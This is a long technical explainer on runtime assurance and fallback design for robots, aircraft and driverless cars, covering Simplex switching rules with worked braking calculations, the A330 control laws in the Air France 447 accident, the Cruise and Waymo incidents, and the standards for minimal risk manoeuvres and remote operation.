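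The guarantee requires that the decision module and the backup work correctly, run on time, and are protected from faults in the unverified software. It doesn't depend on how the unverified controller behaves, and that controller can even be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### The switching rule

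The states from which the backup can keep the system safe form the recoverable region, R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. The decision module runs once per period, so it has to look one period ahead:

*Let the unverified controller act for one more period only if every state the system could reach in that period lies in R.*

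Safety follows by induction. The system starts in R. If a command passes the check, the system is still in R at the next check. If a command fails the check, the backup takes over while the system is in R and keeps it there.

For example, a vehicle is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, and its backup brakes at b. The backup can stop in time if d is at least v²/(2b). During a period T, the unverified controller might accelerate at up to a, so in the worst case the vehicle covers vT + ½aT² and ends the period at speed v + aT. The rule therefore lets the controller act if

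d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², this gives

d ≥ 1.01 + 10.2²/10 ≈ 11.4 m.

Braking from the current speed takes 10 metres. The other 1.4 metres allow for one more period at the worst possible command. If the decision module can read the actual command, it can use that instead of the worst case. A command to hold the current speed needs only 11.0 metres in total.

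*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, looks two periods ahead so that the backup can always take over before the system leaves the region. In this example, that raises the distance to 12.9 metres.

### The backup's own assumption

The figure of 5 m/s² describes the road as well as the brakes. If the road is wet and allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs

1.01 + 10.2²/6 ≈ 18.4 m.

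Suppose the engineers certified the backup for braking at 5 m/s², and the vehicle is 12 metres from the obstacle. The decision module lets the unverified controller accelerate for another period, and then the backup brakes as hard as the wet road allows. The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h, although the decision module and the backup both worked as designed.

The backup's certificate is therefore also conditional: it guarantees that the vehicle stops in time if the road allows braking at 5 m/s². Simplex removes the need to trust the main controller, but the backup still depends on an assumption about the environment. If that assumption fails, a system with only one backup has no further fallback.

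A certificate also covers only the hazards its designers chose. Phan and colleagues tested an artificial pancreas in which a neural network sets the insulin dose and the backup switches the pump off. The backup can prevent dangerously low blood sugar if it acts before the pump has delivered too much insulin, which can't be taken back, but it can't prevent or correct high blood sugar.

### Four ways to override a controller

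Simplex hands over control completely, but other forms of runtime assurance intervene differently. Jäger and colleagues reviewed four approaches in their 2026 paper:

| Approach | What it does with a risky command | Guarantee | Conservatism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Changes it as little as possible | Strong, if the designer can find a valid safety constraint and the solver always answers in time | Small corrections, but they can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary | An optimisation problem in every period |
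| Blending | Mixes it with the backup's command, with more weight on the backup near the boundary | Hard to prove | The backup may have to take effect earlier than necessary | Adjustable |
| Online reachability | Hands over to the backup if any predicted future is dangerous or unrecoverable | Strong, with a new proof in every period | Low at first, because only the current situation matters, but approximation errors build up | High |
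| Simplex with a precomputed region | Hands over to the backup if the next state would be outside the region | Strong, within the model used to compute the region | High if the computed region is much smaller than the true one | Low |

The braking example shows how a filter differs from Simplex. Suppose the obstacle is 11.2 metres away and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². Simplex rejects the command and brakes at 5 m/s². A filter would reduce the acceleration to just under 1 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. The filter gives a smoother ride, but the vehicle depends on a solver that has to find this number ten times a second. That problem is easy for some kinds of dynamics, but for others it is hard to guarantee an answer in time.

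Blending also produces smooth control, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

Most of the work in Simplex happens at design time, so much of the research on it is about the safe region and the switching check. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses the proof that the backup is safe to automatically derive switching conditions that take little computation to check. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) covers how to design a backup that recovers by a deadline and has as large a safe region as possible.

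### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stayed off after a failed check until a person switched it back on. Phan et al. and Desai et al. both automated the switch back, known as reverse switching.

Returning control to the main controller is simpler in runtime assurance than stepping up in a fallback hierarchy. The decision module already knows the system's state, and the returning controller needs no proof, so there is nothing to replan. The switch mainly requires a safety margin. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away after the next step. The neural network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least five steps to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so it can't trigger another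 switch immediately.

If the rover's backup only braked, the rover could stop half a metre from a rock and stay there, and the network would never regain control. The backup therefore stops the rover, turns it in a random safe direction and drives until it has enough space. SOTER formally requires that, from every safe state, the backup eventually brings the system into a smaller region, from which no controller could make it unsafe within two periods. This condition is meant to ensure that the main controller regains control, and the safety proof doesn't need it.

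The main controller may then repeat its mistake. In two of their case studies, Phan and colleagues simulated what the network would do next and returned control only if it wouldn't trigger another switch soon. They also retrained the network while the backup was in control, with a large penalty for any command that would have left the recoverable region. In 10,000 rover runs, the backup took over in 456. The researchers then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions:

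| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have needed the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so these numbers don't show how well the retrained network would do elsewhere. Simplex allows retraining during operation because its safety proof doesn't depend on the network, but in a fallback hierarchy, changing a tier's controller would invalidate that tier's guarantee.

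Returning control to the preferred controller whenever it is safe can still make the system unstable, which is the problem minimum dwell times address. In an example from Kloos and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, the system used the preferred controller 75% of the time under this policy but never settled. With a long enough dwell time, it settled but used the preferred controller only 6% of the time.

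### Several backups instead of one

A single backup forces a compromise between a large recoverable region and a quick recovery. The multi-candidate Simplex that Jäger and colleagues presented in October 2026 uses several backups. Their delivery robot, which has to stay within 1 metre of its path, has one backup that drives at up to 1.0 m/s and can recover from more states, and another that drives at up to 1.5 m/s.

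Each backup's safe region depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate region for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During a trip, the decision module estimates which curvatures the robot will meet while recovering, and counts a state as safe only if it is safe for all of them. It then applies three rules:

1. Let the unverified controller act if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state.
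2. During a recovery, switch to a faster backup as soon as the predicted state is inside that backup's region.
3. Return control to the unverified controller once the robot is close enough to the path and to the right heading.

They tested the design in 1,000 simulated runs per setup, with a fault that reversed the steering for three seconds:

| Backups | Average distance from the path when the backup took over | Average recovery time | Largest deviation in any run |
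|---|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.406 m | 2.8 s | 0.98 m |
| Faster only | 0.392 m | 2.3 s | 0.96 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.5 s | 0.97 m |

Adding the faster backup to the slower one brought a modest gain. The unverified controller could stray about 8% further before losing control, and recovery was a little quicker.

Looking one period of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in these simulations, as the theory predicts, but not on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular tracks with three different curvatures.

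| Look-ahead | Slower only | Faster only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof's model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept every setup within the limit, but Jäger and colleagues found that value by testing, so the proof doesn't cover it. At 0.50 seconds, each backup was safe alone, but the combination broke the limit when the robot switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. A fallback hierarchy has the same weakness, since every added level brings new switches that can go wrong on real hardware.

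The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms control period. The worst case comes from about 82,000 measured cycles and isn't a proven upper limit.

The robot also drove an urban test track three times under a neural network trained on human driving, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Apart from the start and end of each trip, the backups took over three times in total, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path.

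### Letting the two layers cooperate

Runtime assurance normally keeps information from the unverified software out of the safety layer, because a mistake in that information could undermine the guarantee. This can make the system very cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, May 2026) allows some information to pass in both directions between the two.

One safety layer for a driverless car uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm that provably detects any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. In an earlier version, the car made an emergency stop whenever this layer found a critical obstacle that the neural network had missed. The layer couldn't determine which lane the obstacle was in, so the car also braked for objects beside the road.

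The new version adds two links:

- **From the network to the safety layer:** The network reports where the lanes are. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.
- **From the safety layer to the network:** If a planned action is unsafe, the safety layer first sends back the constraints it violates and requests a new plan. It overrides the network only if the new plan is unsafe too.

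Bansal and colleagues tested the first link in simulation by making the network miss a parked obstacle near the car's lane. The car finished its route in seven of ten runs with the new version and one of ten with the old one, and there were no collisions in any run. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone, and both safety layers always stopped it. They tested the second link in a different simulator with a different planner, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes without an emergency stop. Nobody has tested both links in one system.

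They also proved when the safety layer may use a network output. The output must come from a function that neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies under their definition, and if it works, a missed obstacle still can't cause a crash. The proof also assumes that the brakes and sensors work and that obstacles stand still.

The weak point is what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of failure is then f₁ in the old version and

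f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

in the new one. With f₁ = 10%, f₂ = 90% and f₃ = 50%, for instance, the risk rises from 10% to about 50%. Without a safety layer, it would be 91%.

Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal and outside the guarantee of either version. Whether it matters depends on how often both errors occur together. In their test system, one end-to-end network produces both outputs, so a single cause, such as glare, could plausibly corrupt both.

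### The two designs side by side

| | Fallback hierarchy | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The environment may not behave as assumed | The main controller may be wrong |
| What triggers a switch down | An event or sensor reading that contradicts the current model | A command that could take the system out of the recoverable region |
| What the designer verifies | Every tier's controller, each in its own model | The backup and the decision module |
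| Number of levels | As many as the designer builds | Usually two |
| What the system guarantees | Mission goals as well as safety, depending on which assumptions hold | Safety only |
| Typical dynamics | Discrete states and events | Continuous quantities such as speed and distance |
| Stepping back up | Needs a new controller, planned from the tier below | Needs a large enough safety margin |

A hierarchy reacts to something that has already happened, such as a jammed slot, whereas Simplex acts on a prediction and can step in while every assumption still holds. But Simplex can't detect a wet road unless the designer adds a sensor for it.

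Each pair of controllers is limited to two levels, but SOTER lets a designer combine several pairs. In its drone example, one pair plans routes, one follows them and one manages the battery. If each pair is correct and no two pairs control the same output, all their safety guarantees hold together. The three pairs can be in eight combinations of modes, which resemble a lattice more than a chain.

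### One condition in two forms

For safety goals, the compatibility condition between tiers and the Simplex switching rule express the same idea. Let W be the set of states from which tier 1 can still meet its safety goal in its model, M₁. Tier 1's most permissive controller allows action a in state s exactly when

every state that M₁ allows after a lies in W,

and tier 2 may take only actions that tier 1 allows. If W is replaced by R and the action by one period of control, this becomes the switching rule.

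The robot with two routes to a charger fits both descriptions. A state is recoverable if the robot has enough charge to reach the charger by the south corridor. A Simplex decision module would allow the first step north and block the second, as tier 1's controller does.

The two approaches differ in two practical ways. First, R is specific to one backup, so it can be smaller than W. A vehicle 9 metres from an obstacle may be too close to stop but still able to steer around it. A backup that only brakes can't do this, but a most permissive controller includes the option if the model covers steering. Second, a hierarchy applies the condition while computing the higher controller, which can then plan within the limits. In Simplex, the unverified controller may reach the limits without having planned for them and be replaced by the backup halfway through a task.

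The equivalence also suggests that a designer can add a learned controller to a hierarchy by placing it above the highest tier and letting through only the actions that this tier's controller permits. The learned controller then needs no model or proof of its own, and the tiers below keep their guarantees.

The correspondence does not hold for liveness goals, because a parked vehicle with a clear road ahead stays in the recoverable region forever without making a delivery.

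### Choosing and combining them

Simplex is the better choice when the main controller is a black box, the essential requirement is to avoid a few well-defined hazards, and the designer knows a simple manoeuvre that avoids them. It also suits fast physical systems that need a decision within milliseconds. A fallback hierarchy makes more sense when stopping has serious drawbacks and the system can still do useful work under weaker assumptions. It requires a model for each tier, and the system must be able to observe violations of its assumptions.

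Many robots need both a fallback hierarchy and a verified backup. A natural arrangement is for the hierarchy to choose commands such as "go to region 1" and for a Simplex pair to carry them out. The pair covers the continuous movement that the hierarchy's theorem leaves out. Its decision module should be able to override the hierarchy's commands because it reacts fastest. Each tier's model must also allow for the backup stopping the robot on the way. Otherwise every intervention would contradict the model and make the system step down, even if the backup was only correcting a clumsy movement.

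The hierarchy can also handle failures of the backup's own assumptions. In the braking example, an upper tier could assume that the road allows braking at 5 m/s² and a lower tier only 3 m/s². Under the compatibility condition, the upper tier must always leave enough room for the lower one, so the vehicle has to keep 18.4 metres clear even on dry roads. Alternatively, the vehicle could detect the wet road early and slow to 7.8 m/s, at which it needs only about 11.5 metres in the wet. This allows shorter distances on dry roads, but the guarantee then depends on the sensor detecting the change before an obstacle is too close.

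*Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2022) presents a drone system with a normal mode and a verified safe mode, as in Simplex. Unlike an ordinary Simplex backup, the safe mode also replans the mission, giving the aircraft a new goal that fits its remaining abilities. When an engine fails, a monitor identifies which of several stored models fits the damaged aircraft. The software then works out which landing sites are within gliding distance, chooses one and flies there. In a realistic flight simulator, the system landed the aircraft successfully from a wide range of starting positions in wind and turbulence.

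Two recent proposals would give such combinations better triggers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a Simplex layer under systems built on foundation models. It also proposes that each learned component state the conditions it relies on and report "unknown" when they fail. A hierarchy could step down when it receives that report. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) deals with telecommunication networks, where many automatic controllers share the same equipment. It suggests recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and watching for changes that invalidate them. Both papers are research agendas, so neither shows how well its proposal would work in operation.

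## Fallback levels in airliners and driverless cars

Airliners and driverless cars use fallback levels in daily service. Their engineers wrote these levels by hand instead of computing them as a compatible stack, so no theorem covers the switching between them. The lower levels also work differently from those of a warehouse robot. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its lower levels give more of the work to the pilots. A car can stop, but it has to do so among other traffic.

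### The flight-control laws of an Airbus A330

The side-sticks of an Airbus A330 send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each control surface. Airbus calls the rule for this calculation a control law. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, described the laws in its 2012 final report on the loss of Air France flight 447:

| Law | What the stick commands | What the computers still prevent |
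|---|---|---|
| Normal | Forward and back: load factor, or how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over. Sideways: a rate of roll. | Extreme pitch and bank, excessive load factor, excessive speed, and stalling |
| Alternate 1 | The same as in normal law | Excessive load factor, and sometimes more, in a weaker form |
| Alternate 2 | Forward and back: load factor. Sideways: the roll surfaces directly. | Excessive load factor, and sometimes more, in a weaker form |
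| Direct | The control surfaces directly | Nothing |

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. In normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate and direct law, the pilots get only an audible stall warning.

Normal law depends on a trustworthy airspeed. The A330 measures it with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow, and the computers combine the readings as follows:

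1. They normally use the middle one of the three speeds.
2. If one speed strays too far from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. The law stays normal.
3. If the remaining two then differ too much, they reject both and switch to alternate 2.

They also switch to alternate 2 if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots within a second, because several blocked probes could cause such a drop. Direct law takes over after more extensive failures, such as the loss of all three primary flight-control computers.

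The rule about agreeing speeds relies on the environment assumption that the air holds no more ice crystals than each probe's heater can clear. A few high-altitude clouds hold more, and the crystals block the tube until the aircraft flies out of them, usually within a minute or two. The probes on the Air France aircraft exceeded the certification requirements, and the BEA found no fault in their heating computers. The assumption failed even though the parts worked as designed, and the same cloud could block all three probes.

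### The step down on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes, and at 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate 2B, a variety of alternate 2 that keeps only the load-factor protection.

The Flight Safety Foundation wrote in its account of the accident that the flight-control system reacted "as designed". The design was sensible, because false speed readings can cause automatic systems to make movements that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

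The aircraft was still flyable. In the BEA's simulation, if the pilot had not touched the stick, it would have rolled gradually to the left with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, the pilot flying made large corrections in roll and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, and at 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, a stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

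Several features of the lower level made the pilots' task harder. The stick now moved the roll surfaces directly but still commanded load factor in pitch, so roll and pitch had to be handled differently. The BEA suggested this as one possible reason for the strong nose-up inputs. The warning screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and protections, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The pilots noticed that they had lost the speed indications but never called for the "unreliable airspeed" procedure.

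The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning, because the airflow is too weak for the sensors and could cause false alarms. In the deep stall, the measured speed fell below this limit, so the warning stopped although the danger had grown. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by pulling the nose up again, which silenced it.

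A less visible problem was that the A330 in alternate 2B doesn't let the pilot feel a loss of speed through the stick. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot holding altitude as speed drops has to pull the stick further and further back, and so can feel a stall approaching. The A330 in alternate 2B, with too little thrust, can slow down and stall while nobody touches the stick. Certification authorities had accepted this behaviour because the flight-envelope protections made it tolerable, but alternate 2B removes the protections that prevent a stall. A designer who accepts a weakness in one tier because of a safeguard there should check whether a lower tier keeps the weakness but loses the safeguard.

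The lower level also relied on the assumption that a surprised crew would keep control, recognise the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes, which hid the fact that crews weren't using the safeguard. According to the BEA, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known event had led to a large departure from the flight path.

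### What returned and what stayed latched

The blockage made the speed on the left display wrong for 29 seconds and the speed on the right display wrong for at most 61. By 2:10:46, five seconds before the long stall warning, two of the three airspeed systems were giving matching, valid readings again. The aircraft still stayed in alternate 2B until the end of the flight.

The A330 had a different rule of return for each of its automatic functions:

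| Function | How it returned |
|---|---|
| Flight directors, the crossbars on the display that show the pilot where to steer | Automatically, about a second after the computers had at least two valid sets of air data again |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | When the crew pressed a button, once the functions were available |
| Normal law | Not at all for the rest of the flight, in 12 of the 13 similar events |

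An automatic return to normal law might have saved the aircraft, because that law prevents stalls. But the computers would have had to take over during a steep climb while the pilot was pulling on the stick, and the BEA didn't test what would have happened then.

The 13 similar events also give a good reason for the latch. In seven of them, the crew reconnected an autopilot while the speed problem continued, and in two of those seven, the two speeds agreed but were both wrong. A law that returned whenever two speeds agreed would have fed false speeds to its protections. The latch is also less of a drawback than it seems, because the autopilot works independently of the control law in force, as an interim report by the BEA explained, and all 13 crews eventually got theirs back.

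The automatic return of the flight directors had bad results. Before the blockage, they were set to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned, the aircraft was climbing, and they took its current vertical speed as their new target. At one point the crossbars were guiding the pilot to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and later at 1,400. They showed the 1,400 target for about 49 of the 54 seconds of the long stall warning. Only a small text field on the display showed the change of mode.

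The BEA thought that the crossbars may have influenced how the pilot responded to the warning, partly because their disappearance and return made them look trustworthy. It also questioned whether they should reappear automatically. In effect, the function had stepped back up with a different goal, so designers have good reason to make any change of goal obvious to the people who will act on it.

### Driverless cars: continuing the trip or ending it

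Most of the vocabulary for driverless cars comes from J3016, a classification published by the engineering society SAE International. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote its main definitions in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. It is in effect the list of environment assumptions for the car's top tier.

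A fallback begins when the car leaves this domain or a failure affects its driving. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the car there.

The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates task-preserving methods, which keep the trip going, from task-terminating ones, which end it. This distinction is clearer than the usual engineering labels. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) counts a pull-over to the shoulder as "fail-degraded", even though it interrupts the trip, while the taxonomy that Brettin and colleagues use reserves this term for a system that still does its job, only less well.

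| Fallback | Example | The trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full redundancy | A second computer takes over with no loss of performance | Continues |
| Degraded driving | A sensor fault shortens the detection range, so the car drives only on slower roads | Continues |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre to the shoulder | The car pulls over and stops | Ends |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre in the lane | The car brakes to a stop where it is | Ends |

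Degraded driving can reverse the usual order of a fallback hierarchy, in which lower tiers assume less about the environment, because a car with a damaged sensor has to assume more. It can drive only in part of its original domain, perhaps on slow roads in clear weather. This tier is useful if the car is already in that part of the domain when the sensor fails, or can get there safely. If the sensor fails on a motorway in fog, the car has to skip the tier and look for a place to stop. For a tier that handles broken hardware, the designer therefore needs to record which parts still work and the driving conditions the tier requires.

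The choice of fallback also affects what the manufacturer must build. Ferreira and Fallahi distinguish policies that allow normal driving after a fault, degraded driving, or only a minimal risk manoeuvre. The same fault can require different backup sensors, computers and power supplies under each policy, because driving on for an hour requires more backup equipment than reaching the roadside. They therefore treat the policy as part of the vehicle's design and don't leave the decision entirely to its software.

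### Standards and regulation in 2026

The standards don't treat every emergency stop as a minimal risk condition. According to Brettin and colleagues, J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition and leaves out of its scope. ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, covers both in-lane and shoulder stops as minimal risk manoeuvres. It assigns the manoeuvre to the automated driving system itself, so it doesn't provide for a separate backup to perform it.

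The rules for starting again are sparse and don't quite agree. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares them. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction each time a vehicle resumes operation. The European Union's regulation lets a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition once the system's self-checks "or/and" an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone. Read literally, this lets a car resume without an operator's confirmation. In Germany, a remote operator has to check the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. In Switzerland, if the system can't move the car away by itself, only a driver at the scene may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no rule that specified in detail how to return to traffic, or what to do with a car that is only partly working.

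On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted a global framework for automated driving. The framework sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the framework includes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a separate UN Regulation for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

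The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would take effect on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The final round of changes in June also amended its fallback requirements.

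### Why a stop can be dangerous

The danger posed by a stopped car depends mostly on how fast other traffic is moving. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car ahead and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 120 km/h, the driver needs about 143 metres, which may be farther than they can see around a bend or in rain.

The braking itself is also risky. Brettin and colleagues summarise earlier simulations, by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. This could be unsafe under the simulations' assumptions about braking and reaction times. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that stops without examining its surroundings hasn't performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up in a safe place.

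A car that does look for a good place may not find one. Shinde and colleagues describe this as a gap between the fallback that the engineers designed and the one that is achievable in a particular scene. They grade fallbacks from T0, a seamless transfer that reliably succeeds, to T3, no workable fallback, and calculate

gap = achievable grade − designed grade.

Suppose engineers designed a reliable pull-over, grade T1, but parked vans block the shoulder on some roads and the car can only stop in its lane, grade T2. The gap on those roads is 2 − 1 = 1. Shinde and colleagues would have the manufacturer qualify its claim, collect more evidence or exclude those roads from the operational design domain. With a gap of two or more, the claim fails for those conditions unless the design or the domain changes. They also want each grade to be based on a cautious estimate of the success rate, together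 with the conditions and the number of tests. The grades are a proposed extension of ISO 26262, which still measures controllability by what a human driver can do.

Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest excluding a stretch of road from a car's domain if the car couldn't make an acceptable stop there, even if it could handle the driving perfectly well. This resembles the handover condition between tiers, since it limits the upper level to places where the lower one can still succeed. The rule could exclude a lot of useful road, such as long bridges and tunnels without a shoulder.

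### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, the car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

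In the recall report it filed with the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and responded by pulling over out of traffic. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

The first stop was far safer than the one the car was trying to reach. Ranking the roadside above the traffic lane makes sense for most faults, because pulling over gets the car out of the way. But pulling over, unlike staying still, assumes that the space around and under the car is clear. After a collision with a person, a car shouldn't move until something has confirmed that it is.

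One fixed order of fallbacks can't handle both cases. The designer needs a branch for collisions and a rule for when the car can't identify what it has hit. Staying put seems the better default on a city street at night, but on a motorway it could cause a second crash. With either default, the car still has to detect what happened, and the Cruise car's software got that wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

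On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to an account the company published a few days later. But so many of them requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

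Asking for help is a reasonable fallback for one car at one broken traffic light, but it assumes that someone is free to answer. Whether anyone is free depends on the whole fleet, which no single car's model of the road covers. During the power cut, so many cars needed help at once that requests queued. Extra staff would have shortened the queue, but a fallback level that lets the car act safely without an answer is more robust. For a dark signal, that level could be the four-way-stop rule.

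Other shared resources could run out in the same way. Kröger and Brettin point out that a shoulder with room for one stopped car may not have room for several from the same fleet.

### Returning to traffic after a stop

Research on minimal risk manoeuvres mostly ends when the car has stopped, but Kröger and Brettin begin at that point. They sort nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have stopped into three groups: problems within its operational design domain, such as a computer fault, a lost radio connection or sudden ice; reaching the edge of the domain; and events that its designers hadn't considered. The reason determines what has to change before the car can leave. Rain, for example, may stop within minutes, but a failed power supply needs a mechanic.

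A remote operator then has three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it slowly to a better place. Their view of these options depends on the road:

| Where the car has stopped | Motorway | Urban or rural road |
|---|---|---|
| In a traffic lane | There is a strong case for moving it, either back into traffic or to the shoulder | It should move aside if it can do so safely, but the danger is lower |
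| On the shoulder | This is usually the least risky place, but the operator may still have to consider the next exit or parking area | It can usually wait while the operator arranges help |

Moving the car can make things worse. The connection might drop halfway, a faulty car might swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers might not expect a stationary car to set off. Even a car with no fault may be safer staying on a motorway shoulder, because it would have to merge from a standstill into fast traffic. In some situations both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk, and the operator still has to choose one.

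To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts and drew "scenario trees" for five causes. Each tree starts from one cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions. In most branches the car reached a minimal risk condition safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car going back into service temporarily, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. The exercise is good for finding missing rules, but it can't show how often each branch would occur, and Kröger and Brettin assigned no measured risks to the options.

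They doubt that remote operators can reliably make up for the limits of the driving system. An operator may have had little to do for hours and then have to understand an unfamiliar situation at once, using data from the vehicle that has the problem. The pilots of flight 447 faced a similar difficulty, with far less time than an operator whose car is stopped on a quiet street. The BEA concluded that a crew can be expected to respond well only if the warning gets their attention, is believable and identifies the problem quickly, and if no other signal suggests a different action. Those conditions would make a reasonable checklist for a remote operator's screen.

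Kröger and Brettin think that cars could eventually check their own condition and plan their own return, but that they will need outside help while the technology is being introduced.

### Limiting remote driving to places with a safe stop

Companies also use remote operators to get a car past something it can't handle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of roadworks, where the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain and calls an operator, who drives it through and then hands control back. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system is somewhere it wasn't designed to drive. It may not be able to stop safely there either, which would leave the car with no fallback level.

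A better connection reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the company doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using the network. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The safety argument then rests on equipment in the car, which engineers can design and test. In runtime assurance terms, the remote driver is an unverified controller, the stopping system is the backup, and the permitted area has to lie inside the backup's recoverable region.

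Applied strictly, the rule could prevent remote driving where the car needs it. If the automated driving system performs the stop, it can be trusted to do so only inside its own domain, where it seldom needs an operator. Brettin and colleagues avoid this problem with a dedicated stopping system, which departs from ISO 23793-1. They hope such a system can work in more places than the full driving system, since stopping a car safely in roadworks is easier than driving through them.

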